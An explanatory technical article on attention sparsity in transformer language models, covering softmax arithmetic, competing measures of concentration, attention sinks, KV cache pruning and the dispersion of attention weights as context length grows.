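# Attention sparsity in transformer language models

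## Attention weights and the meanings of "sparse"

Nearly all of today's language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a kind of neural network whose characteristic operation is attention. At each point in a text, the network takes a weighted average of information from that point and the points before it. It computes new weights for each average from the text itself, and the weights add up to one. Often a few words get a large part of that total while hundreds or thousands of others get almost nothing, which researchers call attention sparsity.

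Engineers would like to skip words with tiny attention weights, because storing and rereading them takes a large share of the computing resources needed to run a model on long texts. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its output, would like to treat the words with large weights as the ones that mattered. Both goals rest on an assumption about what follows from concentrated weights, but "sparse" refers to several properties that do not imply one another.

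### One attention head from start to finish

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arithmetic for Llama, a widely used family of models with public parameters whose design strongly influenced later families such as Qwen and Mistral. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its result to the vector at each position, so after many layers the vector is the original plus a long sum of additions. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector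 at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to choose the next token.

An attention block contains many heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. At every position, a head multiplies the current vector by three of these matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The names come from databases, where a query is matched against keys to return values. In attention, the query at one position and the key at another together determine how much weight the first position gives to the second, and the value is what gets passed from the second to the first.

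The head first computes a score for each pair of positions. With q for the query at the current position and k_j for the key at position j,

s_j = q·k_j / √d

The dot product q·k_j multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. The number d counts their entries. A sum of more terms tends to come out larger, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a similar range whatever the size of the head. Many papers call the score a logit. (Position in the text matters too. Llama rotates the queries and keys by an amount that depends on where they stand before it takes the dot product.)

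A model trained to predict the next token must not have access to that token during training. The causal mask blocks access by adding minus infinity to the score of every later position, which sets its weight to zero. Each position can then attend only to itself and earlier positions.

Next, the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

It exponentiates every score and divides by the sum, so all the weights are positive and they add up to one. Only differences between scores count. Adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, and the ratio of two weights is the exponential of the gap between their scores: a gap of 2.3 makes one weight ten times the other, and a gap of 6.9 makes it a thousand times. The head's output is then the weighted sum of the values:

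o = Σ_j a_j v_j

Suppose the text is "the cat slept", the head is at "slept", and d is 4. Let the dot products of its query with the three keys be 0 for "the", 4 for "cat" and 2 for "slept". Dividing by √4 gives scores of 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The output is 0.09 times the value at "the", plus 0.67 times the value at "cat", plus 0.24 times the value at "slept". Another learned matrix brings this vector back to full length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, expresses the attention block's contribution to the residual stream as the sum of its heads' outputs.

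An attention row is the list of weights for one head at one position. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads each computes about eight million rows for a text of 8,000 tokens, so any statement that "attention is sparse" is about some summary of all those rows.

### Why two authors can disagree about the same weights

In most of mathematics, a sparse list is one that consists mainly of zeros. Softmax attention is never sparse in this sense, because an exponential is always greater than zero and so every token that the mask lets through gets some weight. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) points this out and proposes a replacement that can produce true zeros. A computer with limited precision may round an extremely small softmax weight down to zero, but the function itself never outputs zero. When people call softmax attention sparse, they mean that it is concentrated, with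 most of the weights small and a few large. They often don't specify what counts as small, few or large.

This is why descriptions of attention conflict. *CSAttention* (2026), which proposes a faster way to run models on long texts, calls their attention "effectively sparse" because most weights are near zero and only a small fraction of tokens carry significant weight. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026), which deals with a model that processes images in small patches, treats softmax as the dense option because it spreads a tail of low weights over every patch, relevant or not. Although the models are different, both descriptions could apply to the same row of weights.

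One such row has 1,001 tokens. One token has a weight of 0.5, and the other 1,000 have 0.0005 each, which also adds up to 0.5. A score gap of 6.9 between the first token and all the others is enough to produce this row. In a picture, the row looks like a single bright spot on a black background, because 99.9% of the weights are a thousand times smaller than the largest. But half of the weight that determines the head's output is in the black part. Only one half of the statement in *CSAttention* therefore holds for this row. Most of the weights are near zero, but it takes a large fraction of the tokens to account for the total.

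Part of the disagreement also comes from looking at different heads. *ProxyAttn* (2025) describes some heads as very sparse and others as dense within a single Llama model reading 8,000 tokens. Even for the same head and text, whether attention counts as sparse depends on the measure.

### Four measures and one row

The simplest measure is a threshold count, which is the number of weights above a chosen cut-off. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (Yang and Li, 2026) uses, among others, a relative cut-off of a tenth of the row's largest weight. For the row above, that cut-off is 0.05, and only one token's weight exceeds it.

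A fixed cut-off is more likely to mislead. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports sparsity as the share of weights below 0.001, below 0.0001 and below 0.000001. The example row is 99.9% sparse at the first cut-off and not sparse at all at the second. The result also depends on text length. Muhtar and colleagues measure on texts of 8,192 tokens, and in a perfectly even row of that length every weight is about 0.00012, so the flattest possible row would count as 100% sparse at the 0.001 cut-off. Their formula also averages over every pair of positions. Applied as written to a model with a causal mask, it automatically counts the masked future positions, nearly half of all pairs, as sparse. The percentage can still be used to compare models at the same length, as Muhtar and colleagues do, but it has little meaning on its own.

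Mass coverage is the number of tokens needed to reach a chosen share of the total attention weight, counting from the largest weight down. In the example, the first token supplies 0.5, and reaching 90% takes 800 more at 0.0005 each, for a total of 801 out of 1,001 tokens. One can instead fix which tokens to keep and measure the share of weight lost, which *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) calls the truncation mass. Keeping only the top token of the example row gives a truncation mass of 0.5.

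The third measure, attention entropy, takes in the whole row:

H = −Σ_j a_j ln a_j

The entropy is zero when one token has all the weight and ln n when n tokens share it equally. In the example, the top token contributes 0.5 × ln 2, or 0.35, and the other thousand together contribute 0.5 × ln 2,000, or 3.80. The total is about 4.15 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Nats are hard to interpret, so it is common to take the exponential, which turns the entropy into an effective number of tokens, here 63. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) similarly treats entropy as roughly the logarithm of the number of tokens attended to. But the effective number describes an even distribution with the same entropy, and the actual row may not be even, as *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) notes for image patches. In the example, one token has half the weight and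 a thousand share the rest equally, so no group of 63 tokens stands out.

Papers also differ in how they compute entropy. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides it by ln n by default to allow for rows of different lengths, which gives the example a score of 0.60 on a scale from zero to one. It also averages the weights of all the heads in a layer before taking the entropy. This averaging alone can make a layer of sharply focused heads look diffuse. If two heads each put all their weight on one token, and the tokens are different, each head has an entropy of zero but the average of their rows has an entropy of ln 2.

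Finally, one can take the inverse of the sum of the squared weights. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, borrow the sum of squares from physics, where it is called the inverse participation ratio. It equals the probability that two tokens drawn at random according to the weights are the same token. In the example, the top token contributes 0.25 to the sum and the other thousand together contribute 0.00025, so the inverse is very nearly 4, even though those thousand tokens hold half of the row's weight. Giorlandino and Goldt interpret a sum of squares that stays well above zero as texts get longer to mean that only a handful of tokens matter. That is fair for the untrained, randomly initialised networks in their theory, but not for rows in general, because the inverse would still be very nearly 4 if the second half of the example's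 weight were spread over a million tokens.

These last two numbers belong to a family of measures that ecologists use to count species in a sample where some species are common and many are rare. A parameter sets how much the rare species count, or in this case the tokens with small weights. When the parameter is zero, every token counts fully and the example has 1,001 tokens. As the parameter increases, the count falls to 63, then 4, and reaches 2 in the limit where only the largest weight matters. The number of tokens a head attends to therefore depends on how much we choose to count small weights.

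One might still hope that the measures agree about which of two rows is the more concentrated. They don't. Compare the example with a row in which ten tokens have a weight of 0.09 each and 1,000 others have 0.0001 each:

| Measure | One token at 0.5, 1,000 at 0.0005 | Ten tokens at 0.09, 1,000 at 0.0001 | 1,001 equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights above a tenth of the largest | 1 | 10 | 1,001 |
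| Tokens needed for 90% of the weight | 801 | 10 | 901 |
| Effective number of tokens from entropy | 63 | 22 | 1,001 |
| Inverse sum of squared weights | 4 | 12 | 1,001 |

The row with one big weight is more concentrated by the threshold count and the inverse sum of squares. The other row is more concentrated by coverage and entropy, and the difference in coverage is very large. The first two measures reward a high peak, while the last two penalise a heavy tail, so if a paper reports only one measure, that choice determines which row counts as more concentrated.

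All four are also sensitive to a single token. Deleting the top token from the example and rescaling the rest makes the row perfectly even, with an effective number of 1,000 by either formula. This matters in practice because the first token of a text often gets a large weight in trained models, whatever its meaning. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average entropy of 1.21 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with that token included and 2.61 without it.

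### From large weights to a preserved result

Researchers usually measure concentration to justify discarding part of the KV cache, where a model generating text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens and rereads them for each new token. The argument is that if attention is sparse, most of the cache is unnecessary. Yang and Li criticize this argument by distinguishing four things it could mean: that a row has few large weights; that few tokens hold most of the weight; that a small part of the cache is enough to reproduce the head's output; and that it is enough for the task the model is doing. They show that none of these guarantees the next.

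The first link fails in the example row, which has one large weight but needs 801 tokens to reach 90% of the total weight. Yang and Li find the same split in a much less contrived setting, where the scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The number of large weights (on a suitable definition of large) then grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, while 90% coverage takes about 61% of all the tokens. Coverage depends on how quickly the scores fall across the whole ranking, which a count of the large weights doesn't measure.

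Coverage doesn't determine how well the kept tokens reproduce a head's output, because it doesn't depend on the value vectors that the weights multiply. In the row with ten tokens at 0.09, those ten hold 90% of the weight, so coverage is high. But if five of them have some value vector u and the other five have −u, their contributions cancel, and the head's entire output comes from the thousand tokens that a coverage rule would discard. Conversely, if all the tokens in a row have the same value vector, any one of them, given the full weight, reproduces the output exactly, however flat the row is. High coverage does limit the error relative to the longest value vector in the row, but this limit is a worst case, and the actual error can be anywhere below it.

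The last link, from output to task, is a somewhat different kind of claim. If every head produces exactly the same output as before, the model will give the same answers, but Yang and Li argue that the goal is to do the task well, not to reproduce the output. In a task that requires finding one fact in a long text, the small weights on everything else add noise, and a head that drops them can end up closer to the right answer than the original. But if the task requires summing up the whole text, the dropped tokens are part of the answer. Closeness to the original output is therefore the right measure for only some tasks. This separation seems to me the least settled of the three, because it depends on what one takes the task to be.

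The chain ends at the task because Yang and Li are writing about memory. Understanding why a model gave its answer requires a further step that the chain doesn't include, from the few tokens that determine the output to an explanation a person can follow.

### Concentrated by outcome, restricted by design

So far "sparse attention" has meant attention that could spread its weight over every earlier token but doesn't. A large engineering literature uses the term for attention that cannot reach most tokens. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, define it as letting each query attend to only a subset of the available tokens or blocks of tokens. The subset may follow a fixed pattern, such as a sliding window over the most recent text plus a few tokens that every position can reach, or the model may choose it anew for each query. Top-k attention,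 for instance, selects the k tokens with the highest scores. Most of these methods then apply ordinary softmax to the chosen tokens, which gives each of them a nonzero weight and leaves the rest at zero.

Either property can occur without the other. A head that gives equal weight to every token in a 64-token window is restricted but not concentrated. However, restriction changes how concentrated a row looks, because softmax makes the weights of the remaining tokens sum to 1. Keeping only the top token of the example row and any nine others raises the top token's weight from 0.5 to 0.99, even though the scores are unchanged.

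The two also differ in how much computation they require. Small weights do not save computation by themselves, because the softmax denominator includes every score, and a program must therefore compute all the scores before it can determine that a weight is small. Tan and colleagues stress that savings come only when the program can skip the work beforehand. Replacements for softmax that produce exact zeros also save no computation by themselves, so *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) distinguishes them from methods that limit which keys a query may attend to.

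Muhtar and colleagues similarly distinguish implicit sparsity, which emerges from training and data, from explicit sparsity, which designers build in. But they use "sparsity" very broadly. Their explicit cases include grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values but every head can still attend to every earlier token.

People often argue from the first sense to the second, reasoning that attention is already concentrated, so restricting it should do little harm. This argument matters more when the restriction is added after training. A model trained under a restriction can adapt its parameters to it, but restricting a model trained with full attention removes connections that its parameters may rely on. Whether that is justified depends on how the model's attention weights, and the value vectors they multiply, are distributed.

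## How concentrated attention is in trained language models

Researchers described attention patterns years before anyone used them to save memory. In 2019 Clark and colleagues showed that the heads of BERT, an early transformer from Google, develop distinct specialisations, as Dangal and Shakya recount in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). In 2023 two methods, H2O and Scissorhands, used attention weights to shrink the KV cache. They add up the attention each token has received so far and discard tokens with low totals. This rule makes sense only if a small part of the text receives most of the attention, and Yang and Li list H2O among the works that assume this. More recent papers have directly measured how much of the attention a small set of tokens receives.

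### How many tokens hold most of the weight

*KASCADE* (Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) measured attention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on passages from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. In almost every layer and head, the 256 tokens with the largest attention weights hold 95% of the total weight. The passages average about 2,300 tokens, so 256 tokens is about 11% of the text.

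This is far more concentrated than attention with random scores, which by Yang and Li's formula would need about 74% of the tokens to reach 95% of the weight. But the significance of the number 256 depends on the length of the text. In a text of 100,000 tokens, 256 would be about 0.26%, and the MuSiQue result doesn't imply that so small a fraction would still hold 95% of the weight.

In a longer text, 2,048 tokens hold a smaller share of the attention weight. *You Only Index Once* (2026) proposes a model whose layers share one selection of tokens. When the model keeps 2,048 tokens, or one in 16, they hold roughly 80% of the weight that full attention would assign. That ratio implies a text of about 32,000 tokens. *Adamas* (2025), another selection method, retains an average of 89% of the weight across six datasets with 256 tokens, 95% with 1,024, and 97% with 2,048.

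Both methods choose tokens using little compute and sometimes miss the ones with the most weight, so the true top tokens hold at least these shares. In *Adamas*, selecting eight times as many tokens reduces the missing share from 11% to 3%, so a small amount of attention weight extends well past the top thousand tokens.

### One token in the average

Much of the attention weight goes to the first token. *Contribution Weights* reports that on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, this token receives an average of 71% of the attention in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 63% in a 1-billion-parameter one. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning.

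Figures for other models are similar. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on novels, in stretches of 2,048 tokens, and found that 60% of the attention weight fell on sinks. Oskin defines sinks broadly, including the first 64 positions, line breaks and any token with more than 5% of the weight in the stretch.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers an indirect check on several models, including GPT-2 and Gemma-2. For each model, it tracks 1,000 kinds of token, which make up about two thirds of a sample of web text but receive only 18–42% of the attention. The first position accounts for almost all of the difference. If the remaining attention is proportional to token frequency, the first position must receive between a third and three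 quarters of the total.

The drastic effect of this token on the 8B model's entropy also appears in two smaller Llama models. *Contribution Weights* averages over layers and heads, both with the first token and after removing it and rescaling the rest:

| Llama model | Entropy, all tokens | Effective tokens | Entropy, first token removed | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.40 | 4.1 | 2.42 | 11.2 |
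| 3B | 1.21 | 3.4 | 2.54 | 12.7 |
| 8B | 1.21 | 3.4 | 2.61 | 13.6 |

The 8B model looks more selective than the 1B model when the first token is included, but less selective when it is excluded. The larger model gives more weight to the first token and spreads its remaining attention slightly more widely.

The reason is that the entropy of a row splits into two parts. If the first token has weight a, then

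H = h(a) + (1 − a) H_rest

where h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) measures the split between the first token and everything else, and H_rest is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling. A large a shrinks the second part almost to nothing. Suppose a head gives 0.99 to the first token and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 1,000 others. Its entropy is 0.13, or 1.1 effective tokens, and it looks like a head that picks out one token with great precision. Yet it makes no distinction at all among the thousand tokens that carry the content of the text.

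(The formula also helps with the units, because *Contribution Weights* writes "log" without a base. With a = 0.708 and H_rest = 2.61, the formula gives about 1.37 in natural logarithms and 1.63 in base 2, against a reported 1.21. It need not hold exactly for averages over many rows, but natural logarithms come closer, and the table assumes them. In base 2, the 8B model's effective numbers would be 2.3 and 6.1.)

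Attention is still concentrated after the first token is removed. Most measurements in *Contribution Weights* use texts of 512 tokens or fewer. In a 512-token text, even attention would have an average entropy of about 5.2, or 190 effective tokens, after accounting for early positions, which have few tokens to attend to. The measured 14 effective tokens is a small fraction of that, but four times the headline figure.

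The same correction applies to coverage. If the first token also holds 71% of the weight in the MuSiQue passages, the other 255 of the top 256 tokens supply only 24 of the 95 percentage points, which is 83% of the weight left after the first token. They then miss 17% of that remaining weight, compared with 5% of the total weight before the correction. This calculation combines averages from two different texts, so it is only a rough estimate.

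Dangal and Shakya found heavy attention to the first token by accident. They measured the average weight that a position gives to the token a fixed distance back, on Wikipedia articles cut to 512 tokens. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the weight falls by 87% between 5 and 95 tokens back, but at exactly 100 tokens back it jumps to 3.7 times its value at 5. For some of the sampled positions, the token 100 back was the first one in the text. They left that distance out of their analysis, but in a study that grouped distances into bands, attention to the first token could have been mistaken for attention to distant text in general.

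### Differences between layers

Several of these studies find that attention is unusually diffuse in the first layer. Deshmukh and colleagues' coverage figure applies to every layer except the first, where their method always computes full attention. *ProxyAttn* describes the first layer of its Llama model as very dense. In Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, sinks get less than 40% of the attention weight in the first layer and 84% in the third.

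The models differ in their higher layers. Dangal and Shakya computed the entropy of each layer on the same Wikipedia texts. In OPT-1.3B, an older open model from Meta with 24 layers, entropy falls steadily from 3.91 nats at layer 1 (about 50 effective tokens) to 0.79 at layer 23 (about 2.2). In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it falls to 0.91 nats at layer 3 (about 2.5 effective tokens), rises to 2.25 at layer 8 (about 9.5) and falls again to 1.02 at layer 14 (about 2.8). In GPT-2, it oscillates and ends at 2.32 nats in the last layer (about 10 effective tokens).

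Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, describe a three-phase progression that they call universal across the open models they examined. OPT's steady decline is hard to fit into that pattern, but the two papers measure different things. Chen and colleagues use only the last token of each text and divide the entropy by the logarithm of the text's length, while Dangal and Shakya average over positions.

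Dangal and Shakya's entropies include the first token, so a growing share of attention on that token would lower the entropy even if the head became no more selective about the rest of the text. In Mistral-7B, the share on sinks peaks at about the point where the Llama model's entropy has its early low, though these are different models and the match may be a coincidence. I would want to see the curves without the first token before concluding, as Dangal and Shakya suggest, that OPT refines its focus gradually and that the Llama model first integrates nearby words and then brings in broader context.

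### Differences between heads and inputs

Even a layer's average combines heads that behave very differently. *Sentinel* (2025) reports where a few heads of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, put their attention on 100 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. One head in layer 9 puts 96% of its weight on sink tokens. Another, in layer 21, puts 1% there and 98% on the words of the question, though it may spread that 98% over the whole question rather than concentrate it on a few words. These heads show how much two heads in the same model can differ, but they are not a fair sample, because *Sentinel* picked them for their role in a classifier.

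Oskin's census records how often each head puts at least 90% of its attention weight on sinks. The median head does so at 3.8% of positions, so at most positions a typical head leaves more than 10% of its weight for other tokens. A quarter of the heads do so at more than 22.6% of positions, and another quarter at fewer than 0.4%. The average of 60% on sinks therefore does not come mainly from heads that put either nearly all or almost none of their weight there.

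Non-sink weight is more mixed than it looks in pictures of individual heads. Oskin sorted it into twelve categories, such as the previous token, the tokens two to eight back, and earlier occurrences of the current token. About half of it goes to the nearest 64 tokens, counting the current one. The median head's largest category holds only 23% of its non-sink weight, and by Oskin's criterion just one head in 1,024 is close to pure. A head can put large weights on a few tokens at each position and still attend to several categories over the course of a novel.

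According to *ProxyAttn*, the tokens that different heads focus on overlap heavily outside the first layer, and the heads differ mainly in how much weight they leave for the rest. Deshmukh and colleagues, who also worked with a Llama model, stress that the top tokens vary from head to head, and they keep a separate list for each. Both findings can be true, because two heads may share most of their top tokens and differ in a few, and those few matter more when the list is short.

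How concentrated a head's attention is also depends on the input, although the evidence for this is weaker. Chen and colleagues identified some heads in Qwen3-0.6B whose entropy stays high across 11 tasks and others whose entropy stays low. The low-entropy heads mostly attend to sinks or nearby tokens, while the high-entropy heads pick out tokens from across the text. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports less stability in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some heads have near-zero entropy throughout a text and others fluctuate, but a head can switch type from one text to the next. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues selected heads for being consistent.

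I would be careful with the near-zero entropies, though. Xu and colleagues set the limit at 0.00001, which requires one item to hold all but about a millionth of the weight. They compute these entropies on a condensed matrix, not on the head's actual attention. In that matrix, the largest and smallest entries of the queries and keys stand in for whole segments of text. Extreme entries produce extreme scores, and the published formula omits the usual division by √d. Both make the softmax sharper than it is in the actual head. The finding that heads change with the input may well still hold.

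Few studies directly measure how coverage changes from task to task. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) measures accuracy instead. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tests, the share of tokens required to reach 95% of a model's normal performance varies by type of task and is below 1% for most types.

A single average hides most of this variation. The 8B Llama model's mean entropy of 1.21 could come from half the heads having an entropy of 0.10 and the other half 2.32. The effective numbers of tokens would then be 1.1 and 10, and no head would be near the 3.4 that the mean suggests. An average coverage of 89% could likewise mean many heads at 99% and a few at 50%, and those few are a concern for anyone who drops tokens. Deshmukh and colleagues apparently met this problem in practice. To decide which layers could share a list of top tokens, they scored each prompt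 by its worst position instead of its average, and found that this gave a more robust choice.

### From 4,000 tokens to 128,000

Yang and Li provide the broadest evidence on how attention concentration changes with text length. They tested five open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B) on Wikipedia text of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. For each head, they counted the attention weights above a tenth of the largest one. This count grows more slowly than the text in 96% of the heads they could test in the 70B Llama model, and in at least 98.6% in each of the others. On books from Project Gutenberg, the same is true of about 99% of heads in the three models they checked.

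Yang and Li sort heads into three types. Sink heads put much of their attention weight on the first tokens, concentrated heads have a few dominant tokens elsewhere, and dense heads spread their weight broadly. Sink and concentrated heads typically have one to seven large weights. The count is 12 to 19 at the longest sequence lengths in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, where dense heads are common.

For sink heads, however, the measure almost guarantees this result. If the first token has a weight of 0.7, the cut-off is 0.07, and at most four other tokens can exceed it because their weights sum to only 0.3. The count therefore cannot exceed five, even if the rest of the attention spreads more thinly as the text grows. This makes slow growth in the count weak evidence that a fixed number of tokens will keep covering most of the weight.

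To test coverage separately, Yang and Li fitted a two-parameter curve to the ranked attention scores at 4,000 tokens and used it to predict how many tokens a model would need for a given share of the attention weight at 128,000. The prediction was off by more than a factor of 1.5, the limit they had set in advance. At a fixed length, the same kind of curve did better than a shuffled control in five of six models. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in the change of length. The largest weight in a row of attention weights changes as the text grows, even where the number of large weights stays small. An engineer who sized a cache from short texts could fall short of the intended coverage or, if the error went the other way, waste a third of the memory.

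All the models in these studies have public parameters, because computing attention weights requires access to a model's internals. The largest is Llama-3.3-70B, and most have 8 billion parameters or fewer. None of the figures covers the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose parameters are private. The range of texts is also narrow. Most are encyclopaedia articles, novels, web pages and question-answering passages, with little program code and no long records of an AI agent's work. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released openly in 2025, is the closest of these models to a frontier company's main products. It is also one of the two models in which dense heads are common, so the Llama figures may not hold for the strongest models.

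## How softmax turns scores into weights as the context grows

Yang and Li's prediction from 4,000 tokens to 128,000 failed because the largest weight in a row changes as the text gets longer. Some change of this kind follows from the softmax formula alone. Every new token adds a positive amount to the denominator that the weights in a row share, so the existing weights shrink. The ratio of any two existing weights stays the same, because it is the exponential of the difference between their scores.

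Suppose one token scores 10 higher than the n − 1 others, which all tie. Its weight is

a = e^10 / (e^10 + n − 1)

If one token's score is 10 higher than that of every other token, and the others all score the same, it gets as much weight as about 22,000 of them combined, since e^10 is about 22,000. Its weight is 0.96 in a text of 1,000 tokens, 0.18 at 100,000 tokens and 0.02 at a million, although the scores haven't changed.

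For a token to keep a weight of 0.9, the exponential of the gap must be nine times the number of rivals, so the gap must be ln(9(n − 1)). That is 9.1 at 1,000 tokens, 13.7 at 100,000 and 16.0 at a million. Each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to the required gap. Because this growth is slow but has no limit, a head whose scores have a ceiling cannot keep a weight of 0.9 beyond some length.

### Dispersion when scores have a ceiling

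Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove this for every row whose scores stay within fixed limits, and they call the effect dispersion. Let all the scores lie between m and M, and write δ for the spread M − m. The numerator of any weight is at most e^M. The denominator has n terms and each is at least e^m, so

a_j ≤ e^M / (n e^m) = e^δ / n

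Swapping the two limits gives a lower bound of e^(−δ) / n. Every weight therefore lies between two constants divided by n, so the weights shrink towards zero at the same rate as 1/n, the weight of each entry in an even row.

The same paper extends the result to whole transformers. A model's vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer come from a finite set and have a maximum length. A feed-forward block applies a continuous function at each position, which turns a limited range of inputs into a limited range of outputs. An attention block returns a weighted average of value vectors, and an average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, however many vectors there are. So at every layer, the queries and keys, and therefore their dot products (the scores), stay within limits that depend on the model's parameters but not on the length of the text. Rotating queries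 and keys by position, as Llama does, doesn't change their lengths. Every weight in every head therefore falls below any small number ε once n exceeds e^δ/ε. The proof covers only heads that attend to the whole text through softmax, so it excludes heads with a fixed window and those that replace softmax with a function such as entmax, which can give exact zeros.

The text length needed for dispersion to take hold grows exponentially with the spread δ, so the theorem is of little use for predicting what happens in ordinary use. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two of Google's Gemma models on a program file of about 4,000 tokens. The average head in the 2-billion-parameter model had a spread of 5.7. At that length, the bound e^δ/n is about 0.07, so no token in such a head can have more than about 7% of the weight. But the widest head had a spread of 14.8, and its bound stays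 above 1, where it has no effect, until the text reaches about 2.6 million tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the widest spread was 32.7, and the bound has no effect until the text is over 100 trillion tokens long.

Dispersion shrinks individual weights, but the total weight on a group of tokens can stay the same. If a tenth of the tokens are relevant and all of them score high, their total weight is the same in a text of any length. Dispersion becomes a problem when the number of relevant tokens stays fixed while the text grows, as in finding the largest item in a set. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head on this task, using sets of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time on 16 items, 81.3% on 256, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384.

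One remedy is to divide all the scores by a number below one, called the temperature, which widens the gaps between them. As the temperature approaches zero, all the weight moves to the top-scoring token. But in large sets the top score sometimes belongs to the wrong item, and a temperature of zero then gives the right one no weight. Veličković and colleagues instead lower the temperature by an amount that depends on the row's entropy. This raises accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on 16,384. The small gains suggest that flat weights are only part of the problem on this task. They call the method ad hoc, and because it keeps the temperature above zero, their theorem still applies.

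### How many tokens hold 90% of the weight

In real rows, the scores below the top one are not all equal. Yang and Li handle the general case by sorting the scores from highest to lowest. Let G(j) be the gap between the top score and the score at rank j. The weight at rank j is then e^(−G(j)) times the largest weight, and the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the total weight depends on how fast G grows with rank.

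The dividing line is the logarithm of the rank. If G(j) = γ ln j, the weights fall off as 1/j^γ, and it is a standard result that these terms have a finite sum over infinitely many ranks when γ is above 1 but not otherwise. Yang and Li's theorem covers score profiles that follow such a curve only roughly. Let η be the share of weight one is willing to lose. If G(j) ≥ γ ln j − b at every rank, with γ above 1, the number of tokens needed is at most

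(e^b / ((γ − 1)η))^(1/(γ − 1))

rounded up to a whole number. The length n does not appear, so a fixed number of tokens is enough for any text. If instead G(j) ≤ γ′ ln j + b′ at every rank, with γ′ below 1, the number needed is at least a constant times n^(1−γ′), and it grows without limit.

A few example profiles show how much the slope matters. If G(j) is 2 ln j, six tokens hold 90% of the weight however long the text is. If G(j) is 0.5 ln j, the same share takes about 81% of all the tokens. With a slope of 1.1, a fixed number of tokens is still enough at every length, but that number is nearly six billion, too large to be useful for sizing a cache. The theorem doesn't cover a slope of exactly 1, where smaller terms in the profile determine whether a fixed number is enough.

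The slope must hold at every rank, because a curve with that slope over the first thousand ranks can still flatten into a long tail that holds most of the weight. Even a curve that fits well at 4,000 tokens is therefore not guaranteed to hold at 128,000.

When a row's scores have a ceiling, G never exceeds δ, so the row falls on the unfavourable side and the number of tokens needed for 90% of the weight must grow in proportion to the text. That proportion can be very small. With the average Gemma spread of 5.7, the dispersion bound requires at least 0.3% of the tokens, which is 12 tokens out of 4,000 or about 3,000 out of a million. Dispersion is therefore compatible with the high coverage that researchers measure in trained models, at least until texts become very long.

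Random scores give another useful case. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then in a long text the fraction of tokens needed for a share 1 − η of the weight is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − η) − σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula comes from a convenient property of the normal distribution. Weighting each score by its exponential, as softmax does, shifts the whole distribution up by σ² and leaves its width alone. The tokens that carry the weight are thus typical of the shifted distribution, and one only has to ask how much of the original lies that far up. For 90% coverage and σ = 1, the answer is the 61% mentioned earlier. It falls to 24% at σ = 2 and about 4% at σ = 3.

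When scores are normally distributed, the highest one tends to rise as the context grows. It is typically about 3.2 among 1,000 standard normal draws and about 4.9 among a million. The fraction of tokens needed to cover a given share of the attention weight still stays the same at every length, because the number of tokens grows much faster than the highest score. A larger σ reduces that fraction, and multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 increases σ.

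### Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with length

Several methods do this with a factor that depends on the length of the text. The best known is Scalable-Softmax, which Nakanishi proposed in 2025. It multiplies every score by s ln n, where s is a number the model learns. Since exp(s ln n · z) equals n^(sz), the weights become ratios of powers of n. A token with a gap of Δ over n − 1 equal rivals now has a weight of about

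1 / (1 + n^(1 − sΔ))

As the text grows, this weight rises towards one if sΔ is above 1, but still falls to zero if sΔ is below 1, though more slowly than without the factor. The dispersion theorem doesn't apply because the factor removes the upper limit on the scores.

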